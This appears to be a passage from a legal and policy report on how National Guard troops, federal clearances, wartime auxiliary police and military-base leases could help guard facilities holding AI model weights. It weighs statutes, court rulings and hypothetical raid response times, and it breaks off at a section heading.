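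The postings varied widely. In New York, Governor George Pataki sent troops to add to the plants' existing security (GlobeSt, *Pataki Calls for National Guard Troops at State's Nuclear Plants*, 2001). In Massachusetts, the Guard took charge of perimeter security at the Pilgrim plant (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Guard and Reserve Step Up*). Texas kept soldiers at its plants for a year. When the Iraq war began in 2003, troops with M-16 rifles were patrolling the country's largest nuclear plant, in Arizona, around the clock (KSL, *Americans batten down under tightened security*).

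New Jersey's posting is among the best documented. The governor sent Guard troops and state police to three private nuclear plants in October 2001, and they stayed until December 2008, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *New Security Systems in Place at Oyster Creek, Salem and Hope Creek* (2008). The only available figure, 52 troops and officers, comes from a press report reposted in EFMR's *New Jersey withdraws National Guard, State Police from nuclear plants* (2008). If that was the whole roster and each person worked a 40-hour week, about 12 were on duty at any time. Two of the plants share a site, so an average of roughly six were on duty at each site.

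These soldiers and police officers patrolled outside the plants. The companies' guards remained responsible for stopping an attack, because federal rules require a plant to defend itself without outside help. When the Guard left Indian Point, a plant north of New York City, in 2008, the owner pointed out that the troops had never been part of its required security (News 12's *National Guard to be removed from Indian Point* (2008)). The postings are good evidence that a governor can put soldiers at a private site for years, but only weak evidence that those soldiers could replace an on-site response force, since they had never been responsible for stopping an attack and no raid ever tested them.

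It was unclear whether the soldiers in Pennsylvania could have fought. State representative Mike Veon said they were not allowed to carry loaded weapons, and the state House passed his resolution to change that, according to Grabowski's *State official seeks loaded weapons for soldiers guarding nuclear power plants*. The governor's spokesman would not discuss "arming orders" and accused Veon of endangering the public for political gain (TribLive's *Politics and public safety*). Unloaded rifles might deter people who think they are loaded, but they would not stop anyone who attacked anyway.

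Pennsylvania's next governor, Ed Rendell, ended the round-the-clock posting, and critics suspected that he wanted to save money (OODA Loop's *Pa. Pulls 24-Hour Guard from Nuclear Power Plants*). New Jersey kept its troops longer. A 2007 state report recommended withdrawing them once the companies had added private patrols and cameras, and the troops left about 18 months later. By then the companies had spent more than $82 million on security improvements. The Guard in effect protected the plants while their owners strengthened their own defenses, and this is also its most plausible role at a weight facility.

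A governor who wants to repeat this needs authority under state law. Most states let the governor call out the Guard in an emergency, but a general worry that someone may want the weights might not count as one. In November 2025 a Tennessee judge ruled that Governor Bill Lee had probably exceeded his powers under state law by sending the Guard to help police Memphis, though the troops stayed while he appealed. A specific warning from the FBI would give a governor a much stronger legal case.

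### Federal money under state command

In 2004 Congress authorized the Defense Department to pay for similar postings while governors keep command. Under chapter 9 of Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the money is for "homeland defense activity", meaning military protection against "a threat or aggression against the United States". It can cover territory, the population, or "infrastructure or other assets of the United States" that the secretary of defense determines to be critical to national security.

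The phrase "of the United States" seems better read as referring to the country than to federal property, because the same sentence refers to the "territory or domestic population of the United States", where it plainly means the country. The narrower reading would exclude a company's servers, as similar words do in section 161k. The secretary decides what is critical. Of the federal provisions for armed protection, this one probably fits a private weight facility most closely without amendment.

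The threat must be against the country, which limits the cases that qualify. A foreign intelligence service's plan to raid a laboratory would qualify more easily than a gang's plan to steal the hardware and resell it. The secretary must also find that the Guard's participation is "necessary and appropriate". A governor who applies for the money has to explain why the job needs the Guard, which raises the question of why the company can't hire more guards.

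Each Guard member may serve for up to 180 days. The governor can extend that once, by 90 days, if the secretary agrees and the circumstances are extraordinary. On its face, the limit in the U.S. Code applies to the member rather than the mission, so a governor could keep a post staffed by rotating members. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes 42 members at a time, so the governor would need about 85 different members a year. However, Congress evidently did not intend this duty to provide permanent guards. The duty must not harm members' training for war, and the secretary must report to Congress on the activities, the money and the effect on readiness.

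There is no well-known case of the department using this chapter to guard a private company's site. It has more often used section 502(f) of Title 32, which lets Guard members perform missions at the request of the president or the secretary. After September 11, for example, the federal government paid for thousands of Guard members to stand watch at airports under their governors' command.

### Los Angeles and Chicago

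Presidents who wanted to put the Guard under federal command without invoking the Insurrection Act have usually relied on section 12406 of Title 10. It applies to an invasion by a foreign nation, a rebellion, or the danger of either. It also applies when the president cannot execute federal law with "the regular forces." President Trump used it in June 2025 to send about 4,000 California Guard members to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. About 700 Marines joined them.

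California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sued. In *Newsom v. Trump*, a federal appeals court let the deployment continue, holding that judges should largely defer to the president's assessment. The judges reasoned that the law did not require a complete breakdown, and Justice Samuel Alito later quoted that passage at the Supreme Court. Troops stayed in the city for about six months, according to The Washington Times (2025).

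The trial judge, Charles Breyer, ruled in September 2025 that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles. He objected to soldiers setting up protective perimeters and traffic blockades and helping to control crowds, and he did not accept that a protective purpose exempted this work from the act. The appeals court put his order on hold. Soldiers guarding a weight facility would also set up a perimeter, so his reasoning could also apply to them. But the troops in Los Angeles often accompanied agents who were making arrests, and standing guard at a fence would be a milder case.

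In October 2025 the president called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect federal officers and property around Chicago, and sent Texas troops there too. A federal judge blocked the deployment, and on December 23 the Supreme Court refused to lift the block (*Trump v. Illinois*, 2025).

The Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not federal civilian police. The president can therefore use this clause to federalize the Guard only if he is unable to execute the laws with the regular military, and that condition probably makes sense only where the military could legally execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military from doing so, so the president first needs some other law, or a constitutional power, that lets soldiers enforce the law at that place.

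The government argued that the president had inherent power to protect federal personnel and property. It also argued, as executive-branch lawyers have for decades, that such protection is not law enforcement and so does not violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The Court replied that if protection is not executing the laws under that act, it is hard to see how it could be under section 12406. The argument that lets soldiers do guard duty without violating the Posse Comitatus Act therefore also puts that duty outside the clause the president relied on to call them up.

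Three justices dissented, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed only with the result. He warned that the president presumably could not federalize the Guard under this clause even if a mob were about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia before regular troops could arrive. If he is right, a president has little chance of using the clause to protect a company's server hall.

The ruling is preliminary, and the government could try new arguments. Kavanaugh expected lower courts to treat it as precedent in similar cases in the meantime. Just Security reported that the president then announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form". In January 2026 Illinois asked the appeals court to affirm the original order and end a partial stay that had let the troops remain in federal service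 (*Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal* (2026)).

### What the president can still do

The Court did not rule out using regular troops under the inherent protective power. Kavanaugh suggested that the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. The claimed power covers federal personnel, property and functions. A weight facility usually has no federal personnel, and the company owns the weights, so a president would usually have to argue that the troops were protecting a federal function.

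A government lawyer could argue that the armed forces depend on the model, so an attack on the servers would obstruct a federal function. The Supreme Court's 1895 decision on the Pullman strike gives this argument some support. The Court wrote that the government could use the army to keep the mail and interstate commerce moving, even though private railroads carried both.

But the government also depends on private electricity, telephone lines and food suppliers. If dependence were enough, the president could post soldiers at most large businesses in the country, and the Posse Comitatus Act would restrict very little. Courts would also consider *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing private steel mills to keep weapons production going during the Korean War. Guarding a building with the owner's consent is much less drastic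 than seizing it, but the case shows that wartime need alone does not give a president power over private industry. The argument would be far stronger for a server room that holds the government's own copy of a model.

The Insurrection Act, sections 251 to 255 of Title 10, is an express exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets the president use regular troops or the federalized Guard to suppress an insurrection at a state's request. The president may also act without a request when unlawful groups make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a conspiracy obstructs federal law. President George H. W. Bush used the act during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, after California's governor asked for help.

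Read literally, the Insurrection Act's clause on conspiracies might cover a gang that plans to steal trade secrets, but it would then cover almost any organized crime. The act also requires the president to order the offenders to disperse, which makes little sense for a raid that lasts 18 minutes. The act would fit better if armed crowds besieged data centers for days and overwhelmed the police. Soldiers could then make arrests as well as stand guard.

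If another country's soldiers attacked the site, the president could respond with military force, because the Constitution lets the president repel a sudden attack and fighting a foreign force is not police work. But people at the site may not know until the fight is over whether the attackers are soldiers or thieves. The president would have the strongest case for sending troops in advance if there were solid intelligence that a foreign military team was on its way and the company agreed to have troops there until the danger passed. A standing force would be much harder to justify as self-defense if no specific attack was expected.

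### National defense areas

The military can also take temporary control of private land by declaring it a national defense area. Defense Department doctrine defines this as non-federal land that the department controls to safeguard classified defense information or protect its own equipment or material. The senior officer at the scene sets the boundary, marks it with a barrier and puts up warning signs. The officer should seek the landowner's consent but can proceed without it if military necessity requires. The standard example is a farm where an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons has crashed.

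At a weight facility, this would require both an emergency and material belonging to the department that needed protection. The company's own weights would not qualify, no matter how dangerous they were. Suppose the building also held a classified copy of the model that belonged to the Air Force, and raiders blew open the server hall and scattered the drives. The department could close the site to everyone else while it recovered its material, but after that it would have no reason to control the land.

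A national defense area is therefore useful for cleaning up after an attack, or perhaps for protecting military material when a raid is imminent, but not for establishing a guard force. The company might also object to one, because an officer could exclude its engineers from their own building.

The term has also caused some confusion since April 2025, when the administration began using it for long strips of land along the Mexican border where soldiers may detain trespassers. Those strips are mainly federal land that other agencies transferred to the military, so they are closer to the option of building on a base and offer little evidence about the military's power over a company's property.

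### Emergency cover or a permanent force

The Guard cannot protect a facility from a surprise raid unless it is already there. States maintain reaction forces that aim to get roughly the first hundred soldiers moving within about eight hours, which is far too slow to stop intruders who need eight minutes. The Guard is useful when there is some warning, or after a first attack, when a second one seems possible.

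The main difficulty is that a state may lose much of its Guard during a war, which is also when a foreign government has the most reason to attack a weight facility. The number of soldiers needed is less of a problem, since even a small state can spare 42 people for a few months. GAO found that in June 2004, with wars under way in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of the states and territories had more than 40 percent of their Army Guard on federal missions or alerted for them. In Idaho the figure was 96 percent. New Jersey, which was still guarding nuclear plants, was preparing for almost 60 percent of its Guard to be unavailable.

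The soldiers who remain may not have the right equipment. When New Jersey units responded to a terrorism alert in December 2003, they lacked night vision gear, chemical protective suits and cold-weather clothing, and the state had to buy some essentials quickly.

Training is a smaller obstacle for a short posting outdoors. Soldiers know how to hold a perimeter, but they would need instruction on when state law allows them to stop or shoot a civilian. They should probably stay out of the server hall, because a force that rotates every few months keeps bringing new people to the site, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit any of them.

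New York has shown that a governor can keep Guard members on security duty for years. Its Joint Task Force Empire Shield was still patrolling transit hubs after eight years, and sometimes made unannounced visits to the Indian Point nuclear plant, according to DVIDS's *Joint Task Force Empire Shield still serving after eight years*. It had 280 members at the end of 2011 (Phillips 2011, *National Guard on-duty for New Year's Eve*). A standing unit like this avoids much of the rotation problem, and its members get to know the local police. But Empire Shield served the public in a city that terrorists had attacked, and voters may object to a similar unit for one wealthy company.

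Temporary postings can also last a long time. New York sent Guard members into its prisons during a strike by corrections officers in early 2025, and gave more than 3,100 of them a one-week course. About 2,600 were still there in August 2026, according to a local report cited by Task & Purpose (2026). The state had trouble replacing the officers it had fired. An AI company guarded by soldiers for free would have less reason to hurry its own hiring.

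Any deployment under state command depends on the governor, who can withdraw the troops for a flood, a budget shortfall or an election promise. A company with sites in three states needs three governors to agree. A state can borrow troops from another state, but the other state may refuse. Before 2004, New Jersey asked another state for a specialized Guard team three times and got it only once, when New Jersey faced a specific and credible threat.

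Public acceptance is hard to predict. Some people who lived near Indian Point found the soldiers reassuring and were sorry to see them go. Soldiers at a data center that neighbors already resent for its noise or power use may get a different reaction, especially after the disputes in Los Angeles and Chicago. Law Dork noted that even Alito, who would have let the Chicago deployment proceed, wrote that the country has "traditionally been wary of using soldiers as domestic police".

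A company that wants the Guard as emergency cover should agree on terms with the governor in advance. The agreement could limit soldiers to the outer perimeter, leave bag searches and routine arrests to others, and include written rules on loaded weapons and deadly force. It should also set an end date and list what the company must build and whom it must hire by then.

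## What have defense contractors' plants been allowed to do?

During the Second World War, the Army protected private factories without committing its own soldiers by swearing in the companies' guards as auxiliary military police. The guards stayed on the companies' payrolls and could arrest people inside the plants. Defense contractors have no such arrangement today. A company that handles government secrets must follow detailed rules on vetting, locks and alarms, but those rules give its guards no more legal power than other private guards in the same state. Most model weights are not government secrets, so the rules do not apply to them.

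### How a company gets cleared

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may access classified information up to a set level. Despite the name, it mainly concerns the company rather than the site, and storing classified material at a site requires separate approval. The rules are in 32 CFR part 117, where the Department of Defense (2020) put an older manual into regulation.

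Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for clearance, and the company cannot apply for itself. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. An AI developer that only wants better security does not qualify, but it might if it wants to bid on classified work, because a sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need access to classified information.

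The company must be organized under US law and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program need clearances themselves. The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. A foreign investor does not automatically disqualify a company. The company can agree to measures that limit the investor's influence, but the government can still refuse if it thinks the remaining risk is too great.

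Some foreign-controlled companies need a further finding before they may see the most sensitive material. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the program, says another agency may have to agree first if the material concerns nuclear weapons, code systems or intelligence sources. An AI developer that has taken money from a foreign state's investment fund would probably face questions at this stage.

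Getting a facility clearance can be slow. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the Defense Department handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, and publishes no processing time. Those figures come from a job board, so they are only a rough guide. The government can grant an interim clearance while it finishes its investigation. It can also end a clearance once the company no longer needs classified information.

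### What the rules require of guards

Contractors must keep classified material in approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* sets standards for the alarms that supplement this storage. Cleared staff must monitor the alarms under the constant supervision of a US citizen eligible for access to Secret information.

The rule is much looser about who answers an alarm. The company may use its own guards, the alarm company's guards, a hired security firm or the local police. If it relies mainly on the police, it needs their written assurance that they can arrive in time. In exceptional cases the government may let cleared employees, such as engineers, respond alone. Responders must find out whether someone broke in and, if possible, help catch the intruder.

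The time limit depends on how secret the material is. For Top Secret storage, a rule in the Federal Register (1995) gave security forces 15 minutes to respond, which is also the longer of the two limits in the SL5 draft. Under the current rule, the government can allow up to 30 minutes for Top Secret material if traffic or distance makes the normal limit impractical, and responders need to meet the limit only 80 percent of the time. In the hypothetical weight facility, the thief was back at the fence after 18 minutes, so responders with a 30-minute limit could arrive 12 minutes after he left and still comply.

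Such limits make more sense for paper secrets. A good safe delays a burglar for a long time, and an agency that quickly learns of a theft can change its codes or cancel an operation. An AI company has fewer ways to reduce the damage once someone has copied its weights.

Contractors must also try to stop people from carrying classified material out. They post notices that anyone entering or leaving may be inspected, and they may inspect people at random. The rule directs them to get legal advice first, which is sensible because the rule doesn't give guards the power to hold an employee who refuses. State law determines whether guards may do so.

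A security clearance lets a guard work near classified information, but he still needs a gun permit, and the clearance gives him no arrest authority. The Energy Department's contract guards have federal powers because Congress passed section 161k, and part 117 has no equivalent provision.

### Why most weights are not classified

Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific matters related to national security, and its release must be likely to harm national security. Frontier weights might well meet the last two conditions. But weights that a company trains with its own money, on its own or rented machines, are not the government's information.

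The order defines "control" as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. No agency originated these weights, so restricting their export would not seem to give the government control of them, though a lawyer might argue that it does. The manual that part 117 replaced applied a similar test to work that contractors did on their own. It allowed classification only if the work incorporated classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

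A company also cannot classify its own weights to bring them under the rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the agency that awards the contract is responsible for guidance on what to classify.

Two other laws can restrict private information, but neither provides guards. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons design data, whoever produces it, so if a model could reproduce such designs, it would be hard to say whether the Act covers its weights. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep a private patent application secret, but a developer can avoid it by not seeking a patent.

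### What a government contract would change

If an intelligence agency hired an AI company to train a version of the company's model on classified reports, the agency would probably classify that version. The company would be producing the new weights for the government, and someone might be able to extract parts of the reports from them. The company would then have to keep the weights in an approved area where only cleared people could work on them.

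The original model would stay unclassified. A thief who wanted only its general abilities could steal the commercial copy from a less protected building. If the agency only bought access to the ordinary model, even less would change.

The government could go further by acquiring an interest in the main weights and classifying them. Everyone who worked directly with the weights would then need a clearance, which generally requires US citizenship, and the company could no longer run the model in ordinary data centers. Classification would impose these very heavy burdens without expanding the guards' powers.

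The agency could make better use of a contract by writing guard requirements into it. It could require, for example, ten armed guards on duty and a 3-minute response, and the company could accept those terms or turn down the work. But the contract could not give the guards arrest authority, and the requirements would normally end when the contract did.

For an AI developer, the most valuable part of a clearance is probably the vetting, because government investigators can check records that a private employer cannot. Thiergart and colleagues designed a private substitute with five levels of vetting, and they list classified contracts as one way to get the government's help if private vetting is not enough. But clearances are for people who need classified information, so a company with 40 engineers on a secret project could get those 40 investigated, but not hundreds of others who can access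 the commercial weights.

Government inspection would help too, because the government can bar a company with serious failings from new classified contracts. Cleared executives can receive secret warnings, which might give the company time to put more guards on duty. A developer that mainly wants these warnings may not need a defense contract, since part 117 has a separate procedure for companies in a Homeland Security program that shares classified information with critical-infrastructure owners.

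### The Army's auxiliary military police

In the fall of 1941, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, opposed using soldiers to guard factories. He thought it expensive and not very efficient, and he expected endless requests from owners if the Army agreed. The requests came after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and by December 17, 48,107 soldiers and 13,556 members of the State Guards, the states' home-defense forces, were on guard duty around the country. One commander took 400 enlisted men from the staff of a training center in Virginia, which nearly stopped the training of about 9,000 others.

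*Executive Order 8972* (Roosevelt, 1941) authorized the secretaries of war and the navy to post military guards and "take other appropriate measures" to protect defense materials, premises and utilities. Roosevelt relied on his powers as president and commander in chief and took his definitions from the sabotage laws. In July 1942 the War Department used the order to enroll guards at important private plants as civilian auxiliaries to the military police. Their number peaked at about 200,000 in 1943.

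The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. E. C. Atkins & Co* (1947) describes the guards at a company that made saws and armor plate in Indianapolis. The company had about six watchmen before its war work. The War Department required 64 guards, whom the company recruited, paid and had to supply with uniforms and weapons. The company complained that the government had forced this cost on it, and the Court answered that the company had chosen to take the war contracts.

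Each guard signed an agreement with the United States in which he promised to do his duty and acknowledged that he was subject to military law. He could arrest anyone in the plant. The Army could also call him to an emergency elsewhere, so a weight facility with the same arrangement could lose guards during an attack.

The Army was formally in command at all times, but in practice its officers worked through the company's own chief guards, who were civilians, except at drill and in emergencies. The officer responsible for the Indianapolis plants was based in Cincinnati and supervised other plants as well. He gave the chief guards only three orders, all general orders for the whole district. The guards saw the Army mainly at weekly drill, which could not last more than an hour unless the company agreed.

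The Army could veto the hiring or firing of a guard, and it could court-martial one if no other punishment would work. A court-martial could fine or suspend a guard, or demote him within the force. Otherwise, guards answered to the ordinary courts. They had more supervision than the railroads' deputies had in 1894, but the Army officer was distant and rarely gave orders, so he could not have noticed much misconduct on a night shift.

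The case reached the Court because the guards wanted a union. The justices held that the guards were still the company's employees and could bargain over their pay and hours. By then, the labor board had certified unions for more than 105 groups of militarized guards and reported no harm to the war effort. A month after the ruling, Congress barred the board from certifying any union for guards that also represented other workers. Guards in a modern force with public powers could therefore still organize, probably in a union only for guards.

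The Army released the Indianapolis guards from military status early in 1944, and the guards at a Cleveland steelworks that May. The most likely reason is that the danger had faded, since the enemy sabotage campaign that people feared in 1941 had never happened. Without such a campaign to test the guards, the program is weak evidence that they could have beaten a trained raiding party.

### Whether it could work again

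The wartime program would be hard to repeat without Congress. Roosevelt's order was premised on the war, and a peacetime president would have a weaker claim to the same powers. Auxiliaries who made arrests under Army command might also violate the Posse Comitatus Act. *Atkins* does not settle that point, because the Court decided a labor dispute and did not rule on whether the guards' arrests were lawful. Since *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court has also sharply limited peacetime courts-martial of civilians, so the Army would lose its strongest form of discipline.

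The Army kept its interest in private plants after the auxiliaries ended. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the Provost Marshal General, who directed the military police, was also responsible for security at privately owned plants important to national defense. The Army abolished that office in 1974.

Local police commissions outlasted the Army's program at both companies. By February 1946 the Indianapolis company had kept only 11 of its guards, and the city had sworn them in as deputy policemen. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a companion case that the Cleveland guards had city police commissions both before the Army enrolled them and after it released them. The steelworks there employed about 4,700 people, and the city had for many years left law enforcement at the plant entirely to the company's guards because ordinary police could not practically handle it.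 The size and duties of the guard force did not change when the Army left.

The Cleveland guards therefore did not depend on the Army for their police powers. A facility that holds model weights could seek a similar arrangement in a state that still commissions company police, such as North Carolina, even in peacetime and without a defense contract or classified work.

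## Does building on a military base or an Energy Department site solve the problem?

An AI company could move its weights onto land that the government already guards. Since 2025 the Energy Department, the Army and the Air Force have offered land for private data centers. A building well inside a base gets a second fence, armed police nearby and the protection of a federal trespass law. But the company must still guard its own building, and the Air Force would like to move its fences to leave the data centers outside. A government-owned facility would solve more of the legal problems, but the company would give up much of its control.

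### The land on offer

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for large data centers. It also directs the defense secretary to lease land on military bases when he thinks it desirable, "subject to security and force protection considerations". The order contains nothing else about guarding the sites. It replaced a January 2025 order by President Biden, who had also wanted the defense and energy departments to lease land for frontier AI data centers.

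The Energy Department has invited proposals for data centers at four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the former Paducah uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The lawyers Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that building there may be slower than building on private land. Before it leases a site, the department must consider its own missions, the environment and the interests of local communities and tribes.

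The Army and the Air Force have both offered land on their bases for data centers. The Army's first offer covered four bases, and *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026) names the companies it chose for two of them, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. The Air Force offered land at five bases in October 2025 (Freeman, 2025, *Air Force Opens Bases for $500M AI Data Center Bids*) and later at three more in Alaska (U.S. Air Force, *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*). In November 2026 the Army asked for proposals at nine bases, which *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists. *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the land at those nine bases at thousands of acres in total.

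| Offer | Land | Lease | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, Fort Bliss, Texas | 1,384 acres | 50 years | Army conditionally chose Carlyle in March 2026; opening planned for fiscal year 2027 |
| Army, Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | About 1,201 acres | 50 years | Army conditionally chose CyrusOne in March 2026; opening planned for fiscal year 2029 |
| Air Force, five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee | About 3,000 acres, more than 2,000 of them at Edwards in California | Probably 50 years | Bidding closed in November 2025 |
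| Air Force, three bases in Alaska | About 4,700 acres | 30 years possible | Bidding closed in June 2026 |
| Army, nine bases in nine states | Thousands of acres | 25 years, with possible renewal | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Under all the military offers, the winning company finances, builds, owns and runs the data center, while the government keeps the land and collects at least a market rent. Few of these projects are certain to go ahead. In March 2026 the Army still had to negotiate the leases for Fort Bliss and Dugway. That August, Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that most of the other projects were still at the bidding or evaluation stage, without formal contracts. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg were in the Army's first offer and are also among the nine bases in the latest one, which suggests the first produced no deal there.

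The Army's latest offer is mainly about electricity. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026), the Army will consider proposals for a power plant alone, but any data center must come with a power plant. An AI company that only wants a safe place for its weights would therefore need a partner that builds power plants.

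An AI developer may also have no direct agreement with the government. Carlyle is an investment firm, and CyrusOne is a data center company owned by funds of two other investment firms. A developer that wanted to keep weights at Fort Bliss would probably rent space from Carlyle, which would rent the land from the Army. Any promise about guards would have to be in both contracts.

### Who guards a leased parcel

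The published documents mostly make the company responsible for security. For the U.S. Army's first offer, bidders had to submit their own plan for addressing physical, cyber and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The Army also told bidders that the main lease terms were not open to further negotiation, so a company could not easily bargain for soldiers to guard its site. In a 2026 notice about power plants on seven other bases, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers listed security among the tenant's responsibilities.

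The Air Force has gone further in separating the data centers from its bases. In the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, it promises to make "every effort" to "move the fence", if feasible, so that people can reach the site without going through base security. Otherwise builders and operators would have to meet the base's entry requirements. This is convenient for a commercial data center with many contractors, but a weight facility would lose the second fence, which is a large part of the reason for being there. At Edwards the fence may be fairly easy to move, because the parcels lie around the inside of the base's perimeter, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*

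The U.S. Air Force plans to charge tenants in Alaska per call for emergency services, according to summaries of its answers to bidders that accompany its *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2026). The summaries do not specify whether those services include armed police or only firefighters and ambulances. A company should settle that, and how fast the police must arrive, before it signs.

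The leasing statute, section 2667 of Title 10, does not expand guards' powers. It lets the military rent out land it still needs to keep, and it makes the company a tenant rather than a contractor. It could still be useful because the tenant may pay rent in kind, including by protecting or improving military property. The Army prefers payment in kind for its latest offer, so a company could offer to put sensors on the part of the base fence nearest its building.

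### Whose law applies on the land

State law may or may not apply on a military base, even though the federal government owns the land. On land under exclusive federal jurisdiction, the state has given up nearly all of its authority. Robbery, theft and assault there are federal crimes, and where Congress has not defined an offense, the Assimilative Crimes Act applies the state's definition. Local police generally cannot enforce state law on such land, so a county sheriff's deputy who responds to an alarm may have no power to arrest the intruders.

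Under concurrent (shared) jurisdiction, both federal and state law apply, so military police can make arrests under federal law and the sheriff can make them under state law. This arrangement probably suits a facility that holds model weights best. If the government has only proprietary jurisdiction, it is an ordinary landowner in most respects. State law applies in full, and federal officers can act only on federal offenses, such as trespass on a base or theft of government property.

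A single base can contain all three kinds of land. The National Law Review notes that some of the sites in the Army's latest offer are under exclusive jurisdiction. That may free a company from some state and local regulation, but it also makes the legal status of its guards uncertain. State civil laws passed after the state gave up the land usually do not apply there, so a newer guard-licensing law, and any arrest power that comes with a license, may not apply. State weapons crimes may still apply through the Assimilative Crimes Act, so a company cannot rely on exclusive jurisdiction to avoid a state ban on large magazines.

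The military can fix some of this by returning some or all jurisdiction to the state under section 2683 of Title 10. Doing so would make sense for any parcel where the base's fence moves, because the data center could otherwise end up outside the guarded area but on land where the local police have little authority.

### Trespass laws and protective powers

Under section 1382 of Title 18, it is a federal crime to enter a military base for a purpose that a law or regulation prohibits, or to return after being removed or ordered to stay away by an officer in command. The maximum penalty is only six months in prison, but as at the oil reserve, the offense is useful mainly because it allows an early arrest.

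The law may cover land that a company leases. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Air Force had barred a protester from Vandenberg Air Force Base, in California, but he kept returning to a protest area beside a public highway that crosses the base. The Supreme Court ruled that this area was still part of the base because it lay within the boundary and under the commander's authority, even though the military did not have exclusive possession of it. A leased parcel could meet the same test if the lease leaves the commander some authority over who enters. The argument is weaker if the Air Force moves the fence so that the parcel is outside it and gives the company sole control of the gate.

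People designated under section 2672 of Title 10 enforce these laws. The section requires the defense secretary to protect property "under the jurisdiction, custody, or control" of his department and the people on it. To do so, he may designate soldiers or civilian employees to carry firearms and make arrests, with powers close to those of Federal Protective Service officers. The designated civilians may also work outside the base as far as its protection requires, so they could question someone who keeps photographing the fence from a public road.

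The secretary cannot give these powers to a company's guards, because section 2672 covers only his department's own personnel. Section 2465 of the same title also generally bars the department from paying contractors for security guards at bases in the United States. Congress relaxed that ban for some years after September 11, when many soldiers were deployed. Without another such exception, a base that sends its military police to a war may have trouble replacing them. The ban applies only to the department's money, so a tenant can still pay for its own guards.

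A different trespass law, section 2278a of Title 42, covers the Energy Department's sites. It lets the department ban unauthorized entry and the carrying of weapons or explosives onto its property, if it posts the rules there. The maximum penalty is a year in prison if a fence, wall or other barrier encloses the property.

### Intruders at the fence and at the door

Suppose an AI company has a building 2 miles inside the fence of an Army base, on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction. Four raiders cut the base fence and drive to the company's fence in 4 minutes. As in the earlier example, they then need 8 minutes to reach the servers. The nearest military police patrol is 10 minutes away. If a sensor on the base fence detects the raiders, the patrol arrives 2 minutes before they reach the servers. If the first alarm comes from the company's fence, the patrol arrives 2 minutes after they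 reach the servers, which is too late to prevent sabotage, though raiders who came to steal the weights would still be inside.

A very large base would be hard to surround with sensors. Edwards covers 300,000 acres, according to Freeman, so its boundary must be more than 75 miles long. On a base like that, the outer fence may do more to stop people from wandering in than to detect a raid.

The law is fairly clear at the outer fence. The raiders have violated section 1382, and any soldier or civilian officer whom the secretary has designated under section 2672 may stop and arrest them. Soldiers can do this without violating the Posse Comitatus Act, because Congress has authorized it and because courts have long let the military keep order on its own bases. They may shoot if the raiders threaten someone's life, but not merely because the raiders have cut a fence. The company's guards have no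 special authority here, because the land is not the company's.

The company's guards will probably be the first to meet the raiders at the building's inner door. They have only the usual rights to self-defense and citizen's arrest, perhaps as state law defined them when the Army took over the land. They might not have guns, because a base commander controls which weapons civilians may bring onto the base.

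Military police who follow the raiders inside can arrest them for burglary or robbery, which are federal offenses on this land. It is less certain that the Army could post a permanent guard at the door. The Army still owns the land, but the company owns the building and its contents, and the lease gives the company possession. A lawyer for the Army could argue that the parcel remains under the department's "jurisdiction" and that the duty to protect people on it covers the company's staff. That argument is stronger than any available for a building on private land, but it would be safer to state both points in the lease.

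If one of the raiders runs out unarmed with a bag of drives, neither group may shoot him just to save the weights. The Defense Department's rule on assets vital to national security covers only the department's own assets, and the weights belong to the company. But he is still 2 miles from the base fence, and the base can close its gates and send more patrols. That makes escape much harder than if he only had to reach a public road, though it doesn't help if he has already sent the weights out over a network.

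At an Energy Department site, the nearest armed force might be contract guards who protect nuclear material. They could arrest raiders for trespass if the department had posted no-trespassing notices on the leased parcel and still had jurisdiction over it. The rules that allow deadly force to protect nuclear material would not cover the weights. The guards' main duty would still be to protect the nuclear material, and they would have good reason to stay with it if the raid looked like a diversion.

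### A facility that the government owns

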